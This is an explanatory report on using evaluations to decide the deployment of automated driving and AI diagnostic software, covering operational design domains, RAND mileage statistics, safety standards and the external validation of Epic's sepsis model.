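# Using AI evaluations to decide where automated driving and AI diagnosis are safe to deploy

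## What is being decided, and what a failure costs

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle for sustained periods without human control. AI diagnostic software takes a medical image or other patient data and returns a finding, such as that the patient should see a specialist. Both are already in public use. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) and gives a result without a specialist reading the images.

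In a deployment decision, someone decides whether one particular system may operate in particular conditions under a particular degree of human supervision, and later whether to change or end that permission. Whether the system is safe can't be answered until the system, the conditions and the supervision are all specified.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, in the version that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025, covers driving on freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots within a mapped area, at every speed limit and hour, in rain and in fog. It rules out driverless trips when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Even a long and excellent record on dry streets therefore doesn't show how well the same car would drive on snow or ice. When a trained driver is aboard and the car meets conditions outside its limits,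 it alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip. Drivers may also step in at any other time, and are more likely to do so in unusual traffic, so a good record with drivers aboard reflects the performance of both the car and the driver.

The conditions on IDx-DR concern patients and cameras. The FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. The company's *Indications for Use* sets a minimum age of 22 and excludes pregnant patients, patients with certain eye diseases, and anyone who reports blurred vision, floaters or uncorrectable loss of sight. Presumably a person with such symptoms needs an eye examination whatever the software finds. The FDA cleared a rival program, EyeArt, for two Canon cameras as well as the Topcon, so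 a clinic that owns one of those Canons can use it with EyeArt but not, under the FDA's terms, with LumineticsCore.

### Drawing the line around a system

Engineers design a driving system for specific roads, areas, speeds, weather and times, which they call its operational design domain. Medical regulators authorise a device for an intended use, meaning specific patients, a condition, a setting and a role. Both terms define the situations that the evidence is supposed to cover, and the permission applies only to those situations. The FDA's standard clearance letter, for example, finds a device equivalent to an older one only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure".

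The two sectors differ in who checks that a system is used within its limits. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the "levels" of automation, the more automated systems monitor whether they are within the conditions they were designed for, and do not operate outside them. If a Waymo car meets conditions beyond its limits, it should bring itself to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road. Retinal software can reject a blurred photograph, but a photograph doesn't show whether the patient sees floaters or is pregnant, so much of the checking depends on how reliably clinic staff ask.

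SAE International notes that a manufacturer may draw a system's operating domain narrowly for business reasons, such as revenue or how much risk it will accept. A street may be outside the domain because the car cannot handle it or because the company sees no customers there, so the boundary does not always show where the system begins to fail.

### Degrees of supervision

The SAE levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives anywhere a competent person could). Diagnosis has no equally established numbered scale, but people who work with imaging software commonly distinguish a second reader, a triage tool and a system that reads alone. The SAE levels and these three roles correspond roughly as follows.

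| What the person does | On the road | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | Level 2: the system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and corrects it | Second reader: a clinician reads every image, and the software adds its own marks or opinion |
| Responds to a prompt | Level 3: the system drives in set conditions; a person in the driver's seat takes over on request | Triage: the software sorts the cases, and clinicians turn first to those it flags |
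| Nothing while the system works | Level 4: the system drives alone within its operational design domain and handles its own failures | Reading alone: the software issues a result that no clinician has checked against the image |

Level 3 driving is only loosely comparable to AI triage. A Level 3 car alerts a person to take over, whereas triage software doesn't alert anyone to the cases it leaves unflagged. If clinicians read those cases later in the day, a miss delays diagnosis by some hours. If the hospital stops reading them, only the software assesses those patients, even if the contract describes it as triage.

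Medical software has a published classification scheme, though its purpose is billing. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classes software as assistive when it presents relevant data for a doctor to interpret, as augmentative when it derives something new such as a risk score, and as autonomous when it reaches an interpretation by itself. It divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a step that a doctor accepts or rejects. At Level II, it announces a step that a doctor has time to cancel. At Level III, it begins managing the patient while a doctor reviews the results and can intervene. IDx-DR seems to belong at Level I, since a doctor still decides whether to send the referral. That check is weaker than it sounds, because the device is meant to spare the clinic an eye specialist, so the doctor who may overrule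 the result often has no second reading to compare it with.

SAE International warns against reading its automation levels as grades. A manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to its design intent, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because closed tracks are easy to drive on, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. A description of a driving feature therefore has to include both its level and its domain.

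A lower level of automation can bring its own dangers. At Level 2 the software recognises only some of the events that matter, and the driver has to catch the rest, perhaps after an hour with nothing to catch. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, points out that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Clinicians can also accept a machine's output when they should question it, which researchers call automation bias. Any claim that human supervision makes a system safe therefore needs evidence of how well people supervise it.

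### Who decides

In California, Waymo and two state agencies share the decision. Waymo proposes the domain. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved its amended application on 17 March 2025, and the Public Utilities Commission gave its approval on 1 May. Within the approved limits, Waymo may further restrict some or all of its cars by area, hour or weather. It also says that it completes its own validation before sending driverless cars into a new area, but the public has to rely mainly on the company's word for this.

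Medicine divides the work in a similar way. The developer states the intended use and gathers the evidence, and the FDA decides whether the developer may market the device for that use. The hospital then decides whether to buy the device, which patients to use it on, and who acts on the result. It can choose a narrower use than the FDA allowed, and sometimes should, because it may be the only party that knows how its patients differ from those in the developer's trial.

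### Why failures are severe

When much software fails, it does little harm because someone notices the wrong answer and tries again. When automated driving or AI diagnosis fails, the harm is often permanent, and a later software update can't repair a crushed spine or restore lost sight.

The people harmed by a failure often had no say in whether the system was used. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but the car can also injure a cyclist in the next lane. A patient may agree to an eye test without understanding that no specialist will look at the picture.

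The time available to correct an error differs greatly between the two sectors. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second, so a supervisor who looks away for two seconds has already lost most of the chance to intervene. The diagnostic system IDx-DR, by contrast, returns either a referral or a negative result with advice to rescreen in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). A patient it wrongly clears goes home reassured, and nobody has a reason to look again for a year. This delay also affects the evidence, because most crashes are noticed when they happen, while a missed disease can go unrecorded until it has done its damage.

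A careless driver endangers the people near one car, and a radiologist with a blind spot affects one list of patients. But the cars in a fleet run common software, so a fault in how it handles a situation such as a stopped school bus is present in every car at once. In 2018, clinics using IDx-DR uploaded their photographs to a cloud server that ran the program, so an error there would have reached all of them. Shared software also lets a developer repair every copy quickly once someone has found the fault.

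### What it costs to say no

These are reasons for caution, but refusing to permit deployment also harms people, because human drivers continue to crash and clinicians continue to miss diagnoses in the meantime.

The latest official estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is that 16,750 people died on US roads from January to June 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles driven (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 10 November 2026). Its latest full-year estimate is 36,640 deaths in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The agency will revise these projections, but probably not by much, since they are based on a census of fatal crashes. The rate an automated car has to beat depends on where it drives, because the death rate varies widely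 between states. In 2025 it was 1.50 per 100 million miles in Arizona, 1.11 in California and 0.57 in Massachusetts.

IIHS found that, per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. If that holds, every city that keeps such cars out is accepting some avoidable injuries. The finding rests on about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, covers only one company, and compares crashes rather than deaths. It is not evidence that other companies' cars, or the Level 2 systems that ordinary buyers can get, are safer than human drivers.

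The harm from diagnostic error is probably larger and certainly less well measured. Newman-Toker, Nassery and Schaffer (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that misdiagnosis seriously harms 795,000 American adults a year, with serious harm defined as death or permanent disability. According to Healio's *Diagnosis errors contribute to nearly 800,000 serious harms, deaths annually* (2023), the researchers took national numbers of vascular events, infections and cancers from 2012 to 2014 and multiplied them by the share of such patients who suffer a diagnostic error (11.1% on average) or a serious harm (4.4%). A modest mistake in the harm rate would change the total by many people, and the underlying data are more than a decade old.

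Earlier estimates of this harm ranged from 40,000 to 4 million a year, according to Newman-Toker in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact of Serious Harms From Diagnostic Error*. He argues that his own estimate is better because it covers all settings of care, while most previous work covered only one, such as the emergency department. The broader coverage is a real advantage, but his figure of 795,000 still comes from a model rather than a count. It is safest to treat it as an indication of scale and not to compare it directly with road deaths, which measure something different.

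Neither total is the number of people a new system would save. A retinal screening program could prevent only a small fraction of the 795,000. The case for it is that it could reach patients who are not getting eye exams. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, one of its officials said that about half of patients with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year, as Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* reported. For those patients, the realistic alternative to imperfect software in a family doctor's office may be no examination.

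### The vocabulary of test results

Weighing these harms requires knowing how often a system makes each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. In the trial of about 900 patients behind the 2018 authorisation, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. So it missed roughly one diseased patient in eight and sent about one healthy patient in ten to a specialist. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by changing how strong the signs of disease must be before the software flags a case. Engineers face a similar choice with automated cars, which should brake for every pedestrian but not brake hard for shadows.

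A patient who receives a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease. This is measured by positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Even with good diagnostic software, most positive results may be false where the disease is rare, but most may be true when the same software is used in a clinic full of high-risk patients.

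All these figures can change when a system is used somewhere other than where its developers tested it. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and those it handles in use. A new camera, an older group of patients, or the first snow of winter can cause it. Operational design domains and intended uses are partly meant to prevent it, but a hospital's patients can change gradually while its use of the system stays within the written limits.

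Any measured rate comes from a limited number of patients or miles, so chance affects it. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that shows how much uncertainty chance adds. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals, the usual kind, would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, so a biased study can produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively little. The interval for Austin is probably wide enough to include both a crash rate far below that of human drivers and one clearly above it.

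## How much evidence a decision needs, and how good is good enough

Most trips end safely whoever is driving, so an automated car can go a very long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how many miles without a death would be meaningful evidence of safety. They concluded that no developer could drive far enough before launch to prove by miles alone that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

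### A record without deaths

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a steady rate of r per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). If that chance is below 5% for some value of r, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05, so

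r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the death rate after n miles with no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their human benchmark. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death before the upper limit on its death rate falls to that benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The lower the human death rate, the longer the distance required. At the US rate for the first half of 2026 (1.02 deaths), it is about 294 million miles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the British rate at one death per 192 million miles, which would require about 575 million.

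One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent, and fatal crashes would be a better unit. The blog Driverless Future counted fatal crashes instead and got 291 million miles, so the choice of unit makes little difference.

Even a car that halves the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver. One early death is therefore weak evidence that a car is worse than human drivers. After one death, the upper limit on the car's death rate is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

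### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause 3.0 deaths on average and a car 20% safer would cause 2.4. Chance alone moves such small counts by more than the difference between them. To tell the two apart, researchers need enough miles for the gap to stand out from the noise. Kalra and Paddock's formula for that distance is

n = r_a × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(r_h − r_a))²

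where r_h is the human death rate and r_a the car's. The value 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring a car safer when it is no better, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. The gap between the two rates enters the formula squared, so smaller improvements quickly become impossible to show. For a 5% improvement the distance is 215 billion miles.

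Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Kalra and Paddock give these distances:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles (US, 2013) | Miles with no event to show the rate is no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
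| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

IIHS could learn a good deal about injuries from Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, but very little about deaths. Predicting deaths from injuries requires assuming that deaths fall along with injuries. Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone can yet say how accurate such predictions will be.

The formula uses the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE paper, criticises RAND, the driving-technology firm Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for relying on the bell curve. The problem matters most for very safe cars. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 177 million miles, which must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. But the problem hardly affects the 11 billion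 figure, which assumes about a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the bell curve only when they expect more than 30 events.

These calculations also treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes the test distances they give too short. Many crashes go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that beats today's drivers may not beat those of ten years from now, who will have better brakes and airbags.

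### When the software or the roads change

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, treats these estimates as a best case because miles count in full only if nothing relevant changes.

Developers change their software often. Suppose a company has driven 300 million miles without a death, 50 million on each of six software releases. If the releases count as one system, the upper limit is 1 death per 100 million miles. If only the newest release counts, the limit is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The right answer is presumably somewhere between, because most of the code carries over from one release to the next, but a small change can introduce a serious fault. No formula can settle how much the old miles should count, so engineers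 have to judge it from what they changed and how they tested it.

New kinds of road also weaken the claim. If only 10 million of the 300 million miles were on freeways, the upper limit for freeways is 30 deaths per 100 million miles. The human benchmark changes too. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous class of road than on the Turnpike, the safest. A company that moves from city streets to freeways may be entering roads where human drivers have a lower death rate, at speeds where its vehicles' mistakes do more damage.

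Shared software also undermines the assumption that deaths are independent. A defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and a power cut that turns off the traffic lights could cause hundreds of cars to make errors at once. A fleet could drive 300 million miles without a death and then have ten in a week. The 3/n limit allows for chance variation among independent deaths, but not for clusters like this.

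Sensible developers already have some confidence in a car's safety before launch, and the mailing-list post describes research on how much driving adds to that confidence. For example, suppose earlier testing justifies 90% confidence that a car's death rate is half the human rate, and leaves a 10% chance that it is double. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the rate is double falls to about 2%. That is useful evidence from far fewer than 275 million miles, but it depends on the original 90% being an honest estimate, and the developer usually supplies it.

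### One test in two clinics

Researchers can measure diagnostic errors more directly than driving risks, because disease is common enough to study in thousands of people, while driving studies can require billions of miles. The 3/n limit still applies. If software misses none of 60 patients with cancer, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Where cancer is rare, researchers may have to test 10,000 people to find those 60.

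A program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% could be used on 10,000 people from the general public, of whom 0.6% have the disease, or on 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic, of whom 10% have it.

| | General public (0.6% ill) | Specialist clinic (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 60 | 1,000 |
| Found | 54 | 900 |
| Missed | 6 | 100 |
| False alarms | 497 | 450 |
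| Positive predictive value | about 10% | about 67% |
| Still ill among those cleared | 1 in 1,575 | 1 in 87 |

The program is equally accurate in both places, but the people it flags and the people it clears are both more likely to be ill at the clinic. Among the general public, nine out of ten people it flags are healthy, so a doctor should order another test before mentioning treatment. At the clinic, most flagged patients are ill, but the program also clears 100 patients who are ill. A hospital might reasonably let the program clear people without a second reading in public screening, where very few of those cleared are ill, but require a doctor to read every image at the clinic.

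In practice, accuracy may also differ between the two places. Patients at a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so the sensitivity measured there may be higher than it would be in the general public.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether 54 cancers found are worth 497 needless call-backs depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_fp be the cost of calling back a healthy person, including her worry, the extra test and the specialist's time. Let C_fn be the cost of sending an ill person home. If the probability that a patient is ill is p, calling her back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and sending her home has an expected cost of p × C_fn. The two are equal when

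p = C_fp/(C_fp + C_fn)

It is better to call a woman back if her probability of cancer is above the decision threshold. If missing one cancer is as bad as making 50 needless call-backs, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The same weights can be used to score a whole screening program. Its net benefit is

TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of ill people flagged, FP the number of healthy people flagged, n the number tested and p the decision threshold. The last term converts false alarms into missed cancers, here at 50 to one. For the general public, net benefit is 54/10,000 − (497/10,000 × 1/50), or about 0.0044. That is as good as finding 44 cancers among 10,000 people with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores 0. Flagging everyone finds all 60 cancers but calls back 9,940 healthy people, and scores about −0.014. With these weights the software is clearly worth using, compared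 with having no screening or examining everybody.

At the clinic, the software scores about 0.089, slightly better than the 0.082 for examining everyone. But a clinic that considers a missed cancer worse than about 86 call-backs should send every patient to a specialist, because the software then has no advantage. Among the general public, the software does more harm than good only if a missed cancer is considered less bad than about nine call-backs.

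So a hospital can't decide from accuracy figures alone. Someone has to choose the weights, and patients may choose different ones from a hospital manager who is short of specialists. The score also leaves out some harms, such as treating a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. And a hospital that already has radiologists should compare the software with their results rather than with flagging nobody.

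A regulator can wrongly approve a car that is no safer than human drivers, or wrongly refuse one that is safer. If both mistakes were equally bad, the regulator should approve any car that is more likely than not to be safer. Requiring a 95% probability implies that a wrongful approval is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. This ratio is only a rough guide to the usual convention of 95% confidence, because a confidence level is not strictly the probability that the car is safer, but it shows that the convention contains a large value judgement. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components.

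### Five standards

Even if a crash rate is measured perfectly, someone still has to choose what to compare it with. Regulators, ethicists and medical researchers use several standards, and a system can meet one and fail another.

| Standard | What a developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Less harm than human drivers cause overall, including those who are drunk or distracted |
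| Careful and competent driver | Safety at least equal to that of an attentive, skilled driver who follows the rules |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human driving would have caused |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No hazard that the developer could reasonably have been expected to remove |
| Non-inferiority to clinicians | Results no worse than clinicians' by more than a margin fixed in advance |

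Being safer than the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who should not be driving. Britain has chosen a higher one. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without them. Automated vehicles could meet the first aim but not the second. If cheap robotaxis drew many passengers off trains, total road deaths could rise even though each car was safer than a careful driver. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until the principles take effect, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expected them to go before Parliament in 2027.

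*Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on the draft principles, contains no numerical target. British trials will be too small to show a statistically significant difference in crashes, and crash figures will be available only after the decision. The government proposes to judge how the car behaves instead, including whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. It assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will, overall, be as safe as careful drivers.

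A short driving test is weaker evidence about software than about people. An examiner can infer a lot from watching a learner drive well for a short time, because people who can handle a busy junction can nearly always recognise a fallen tree as well. Software may handle a thousand junctions and then misread an object that any child would recognise. A behavioural test is probably still the best a regulator can do before launch, but it needs to include unusual situations as well as typical ones.

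Regulators also disagree about who the careful driver is. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining that driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In May 2026 the UK proposed an amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept. Manufacturers could either model a reference driver or assess behaviour. Two companies could then meet the same standard in different ways, and their results might not be comparable.

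A positive risk balance is similar to beating the average driver, but its advocates pay more attention to comparing like with like. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed this standard in 2017, saying that licensing such systems isn't justifiable unless they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. A fair comparison must account for differences in roads, weather and cars. Koopman and Widen describe a company comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather with average drivers in 12-year-old cars on snowy country roads. The automated car could have a better safety record in that comparison even if it drove worse.

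Koopman and Widen also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes, and an automated driver, which causes some. The car may still be safer than the average car, but it would be safer again with the automated driver switched off. They cite an analysis of a driver-supervised feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the automation on than off, after adjustment, even though the cars did much better than the US average. A buyer deciding whether to switch on such a feature needs to compare it with the same car driven by hand.

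US regulators mostly look for unreasonable risk in particular features. They consider how likely and severe the harm is, how useful the product is, and whether a safer design was feasible. A low overall crash rate doesn't excuse a company for selling a car that rolls through stop signs, because the company could easily make the car stop. But a car with no single unreasonable fault might still crash more often than human drivers because of many small weaknesses. This may be why the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show both that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and that they drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

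In medicine, researchers often test whether software is non-inferior to clinicians, meaning that it is not worse by more than a chosen margin. The choice of margin is an ethical one. If researchers accept a sensitivity up to five percentage points lower than the clinicians', and 0.6% of the people screened have cancer, they accept up to 300 extra missed cancers per million people screened. That might be worthwhile if the software frees enough radiologists to examine people who now wait months, but it would be hard to defend if the only gain were lower cost. Using the method repeatedly is also risky, because each new program could be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

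Kalra and Paddock point out that a non-inferiority test would also reduce the miles needed on the road. If a regulator would accept a car up to 10% worse than human drivers, and the car is actually 20% better, their formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, which is still far too many to drive before launch.

### The case for deploying early

Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, later modelled 500 scenarios for when automated cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*). Their report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared allowing the cars into wide use once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all scenarios, and over 30 years in every one (Canadian Underwriter,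 *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*).

The 10% improvement alone can't save hundreds of thousands of lives. If cars 10% safer had done all the driving in the US in 2025, they would have prevented about 3,700 of that year's 36,640 deaths, or some 110,000 over 30 years at that rate. Most of the benefit has to come from cars that keep improving and from people adopting them sooner. The model assumes that earlier deployment makes the cars improve faster, which is plausible because cars on real roads meet situations that nobody thought to test. But a developer can also learn from test drives with a person at the wheel, and the advantage of wide early deployment is smaller if most of the useful lessons come from the first few hundred cars.

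The policy also depends on a 10% improvement that nobody could confirm. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a car causes 10% fewer deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who followed the policy would therefore have to act on a forecast, and a car forecast to be 10% safer could easily be 20% more dangerous. A stricter threshold would leave some room for error.

A small pilot avoids much of this problem. A car twice as deadly as a human driver would cause about one extra death in every 92 million miles, so a 10-million-mile pilot would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of causing an extra death. The same car in wide use would kill thousands. So it makes sense to require modest evidence for a small deployment and much stronger evidence before a large one. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach, with pilot studies and rules that regulators plan from the start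 to revise as they learn.

### What a lower average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a fall in total deaths (a "positive risk balance") is necessary but not sufficient to justify deployment. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

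One of several objections in cases like these is that some victims would have lived if humans had been driving. This alone is not a strong reason to refuse a safer system, because almost any safety measure changes who dies. An airbag, for example, occasionally kills someone who would have survived without it. If the system lowers the risk for every road user, everyone has a reason to accept it in advance, even though nobody knows who the victims will be.

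Negligence is a more serious objection. A human who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing to 40 years of careful driving, and Koopman and Widen argue that a company shouldn't be able to defend itself by pointing to its fleet's average safety. The school-bus and stop-sign cases also involve faults that a developer could probably fix. The choice is then between deploying the car with the fault and deploying it without, so the lives the car saves elsewhere don't excuse leaving the fault in place. Kalra and Groves's argument against delay is much stronger when nobody yet knows how to fix the fault.

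The hardest cases are those where risk moves from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but more pedestrians die, and pedestrians gain nothing from the new cars. If the company could find no way to protect them, a strict rule against raising the risk to any group would keep the cars off the road, and the 900 lives would not be saved. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that limits on shifting risk may reduce the technology's total benefit. The British draft principles are looser. They rule out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and don't define "disproportionate".

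Averages can hide the same problem in diagnosis. A program with 90% sensitivity overall might find 95% of cases in nine-tenths of patients but only 45% in the remaining tenth, perhaps because the data used to build it included few people like them. Those patients would have no way of knowing that the program worked badly for them.

Checking each group separately takes even more evidence than checking the average. If one road death in 50 involves a particular group, a fleet would need almost 14 billion miles without a death in that group to show that its members were at no greater risk than before. To find a higher risk to one group before launch, a developer has to deliberately test how the car responds to children, wheelchairs and stopped school buses.

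## Tests on stored cases and in simulation

Developers can test driving software in a simulation where a child steps out from behind a bus, and diagnostic software on stored scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors already know. They can run thousands of cases in hours instead of years, and a wrong answer hurts nobody. But the people who build the test choose the cases, the answers that count as right and the scoring method, and each choice can make a system look better than it will be in use.

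### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Many American hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Epic developed and validated the program on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

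In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then carried out an external validation, a test on data from places that took no part in building the system. They used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in 2018 and 2019. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Epic's documents and other earlier reports gave the program an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

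At the threshold Michigan used, which was within the range Epic suggested, the program had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and sent alerts for 18% of all stays. About seven in eight alerts were therefore false. The program also added little to what staff already knew. Healthcare IT News reported that it identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

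The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In outside tests of this version, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of statistical model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they agreed fairly well with the outside test. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old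 version.

### Choices that change the score

The two Michigan studies also show how much a result depends on the way researchers build the test, starting with which cases they include. Suppose a program finds 98% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. If four-fifths of the cancers in the test set are large, its sensitivity is 92%. In a screening clinic where only two-fifths are large, its sensitivity falls to 81%. A team that collects old cases can easily include too many large tumours, because obvious cancers have the clearest records.

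Leaving patients out has a similar effect. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new sepsis scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores are unreliable then. Following this advice, the 2026 researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The reported sensitivity of 60% applies only to the remaining patients. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, as they would be in practice, the sensitivity is 42%.

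Someone also has to choose the reference answer, the diagnosis that the test counts as correct. Epic had originally defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers called that definition imprecise but did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis. So the gap between the two AUCs came partly from a disagreement about who had sepsis and when it began.

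A reference answer can also depend on the doctors the software is meant to help. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed would count as not having it. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture that later confirmed the alert. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, though there could still be a small effect.

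The first version of the program had a related fault, because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the program was partly predicting what the doctor had just decided. Researchers can test for this by counting only the scores that came before the first sign that a doctor suspected an infection. Under this test, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

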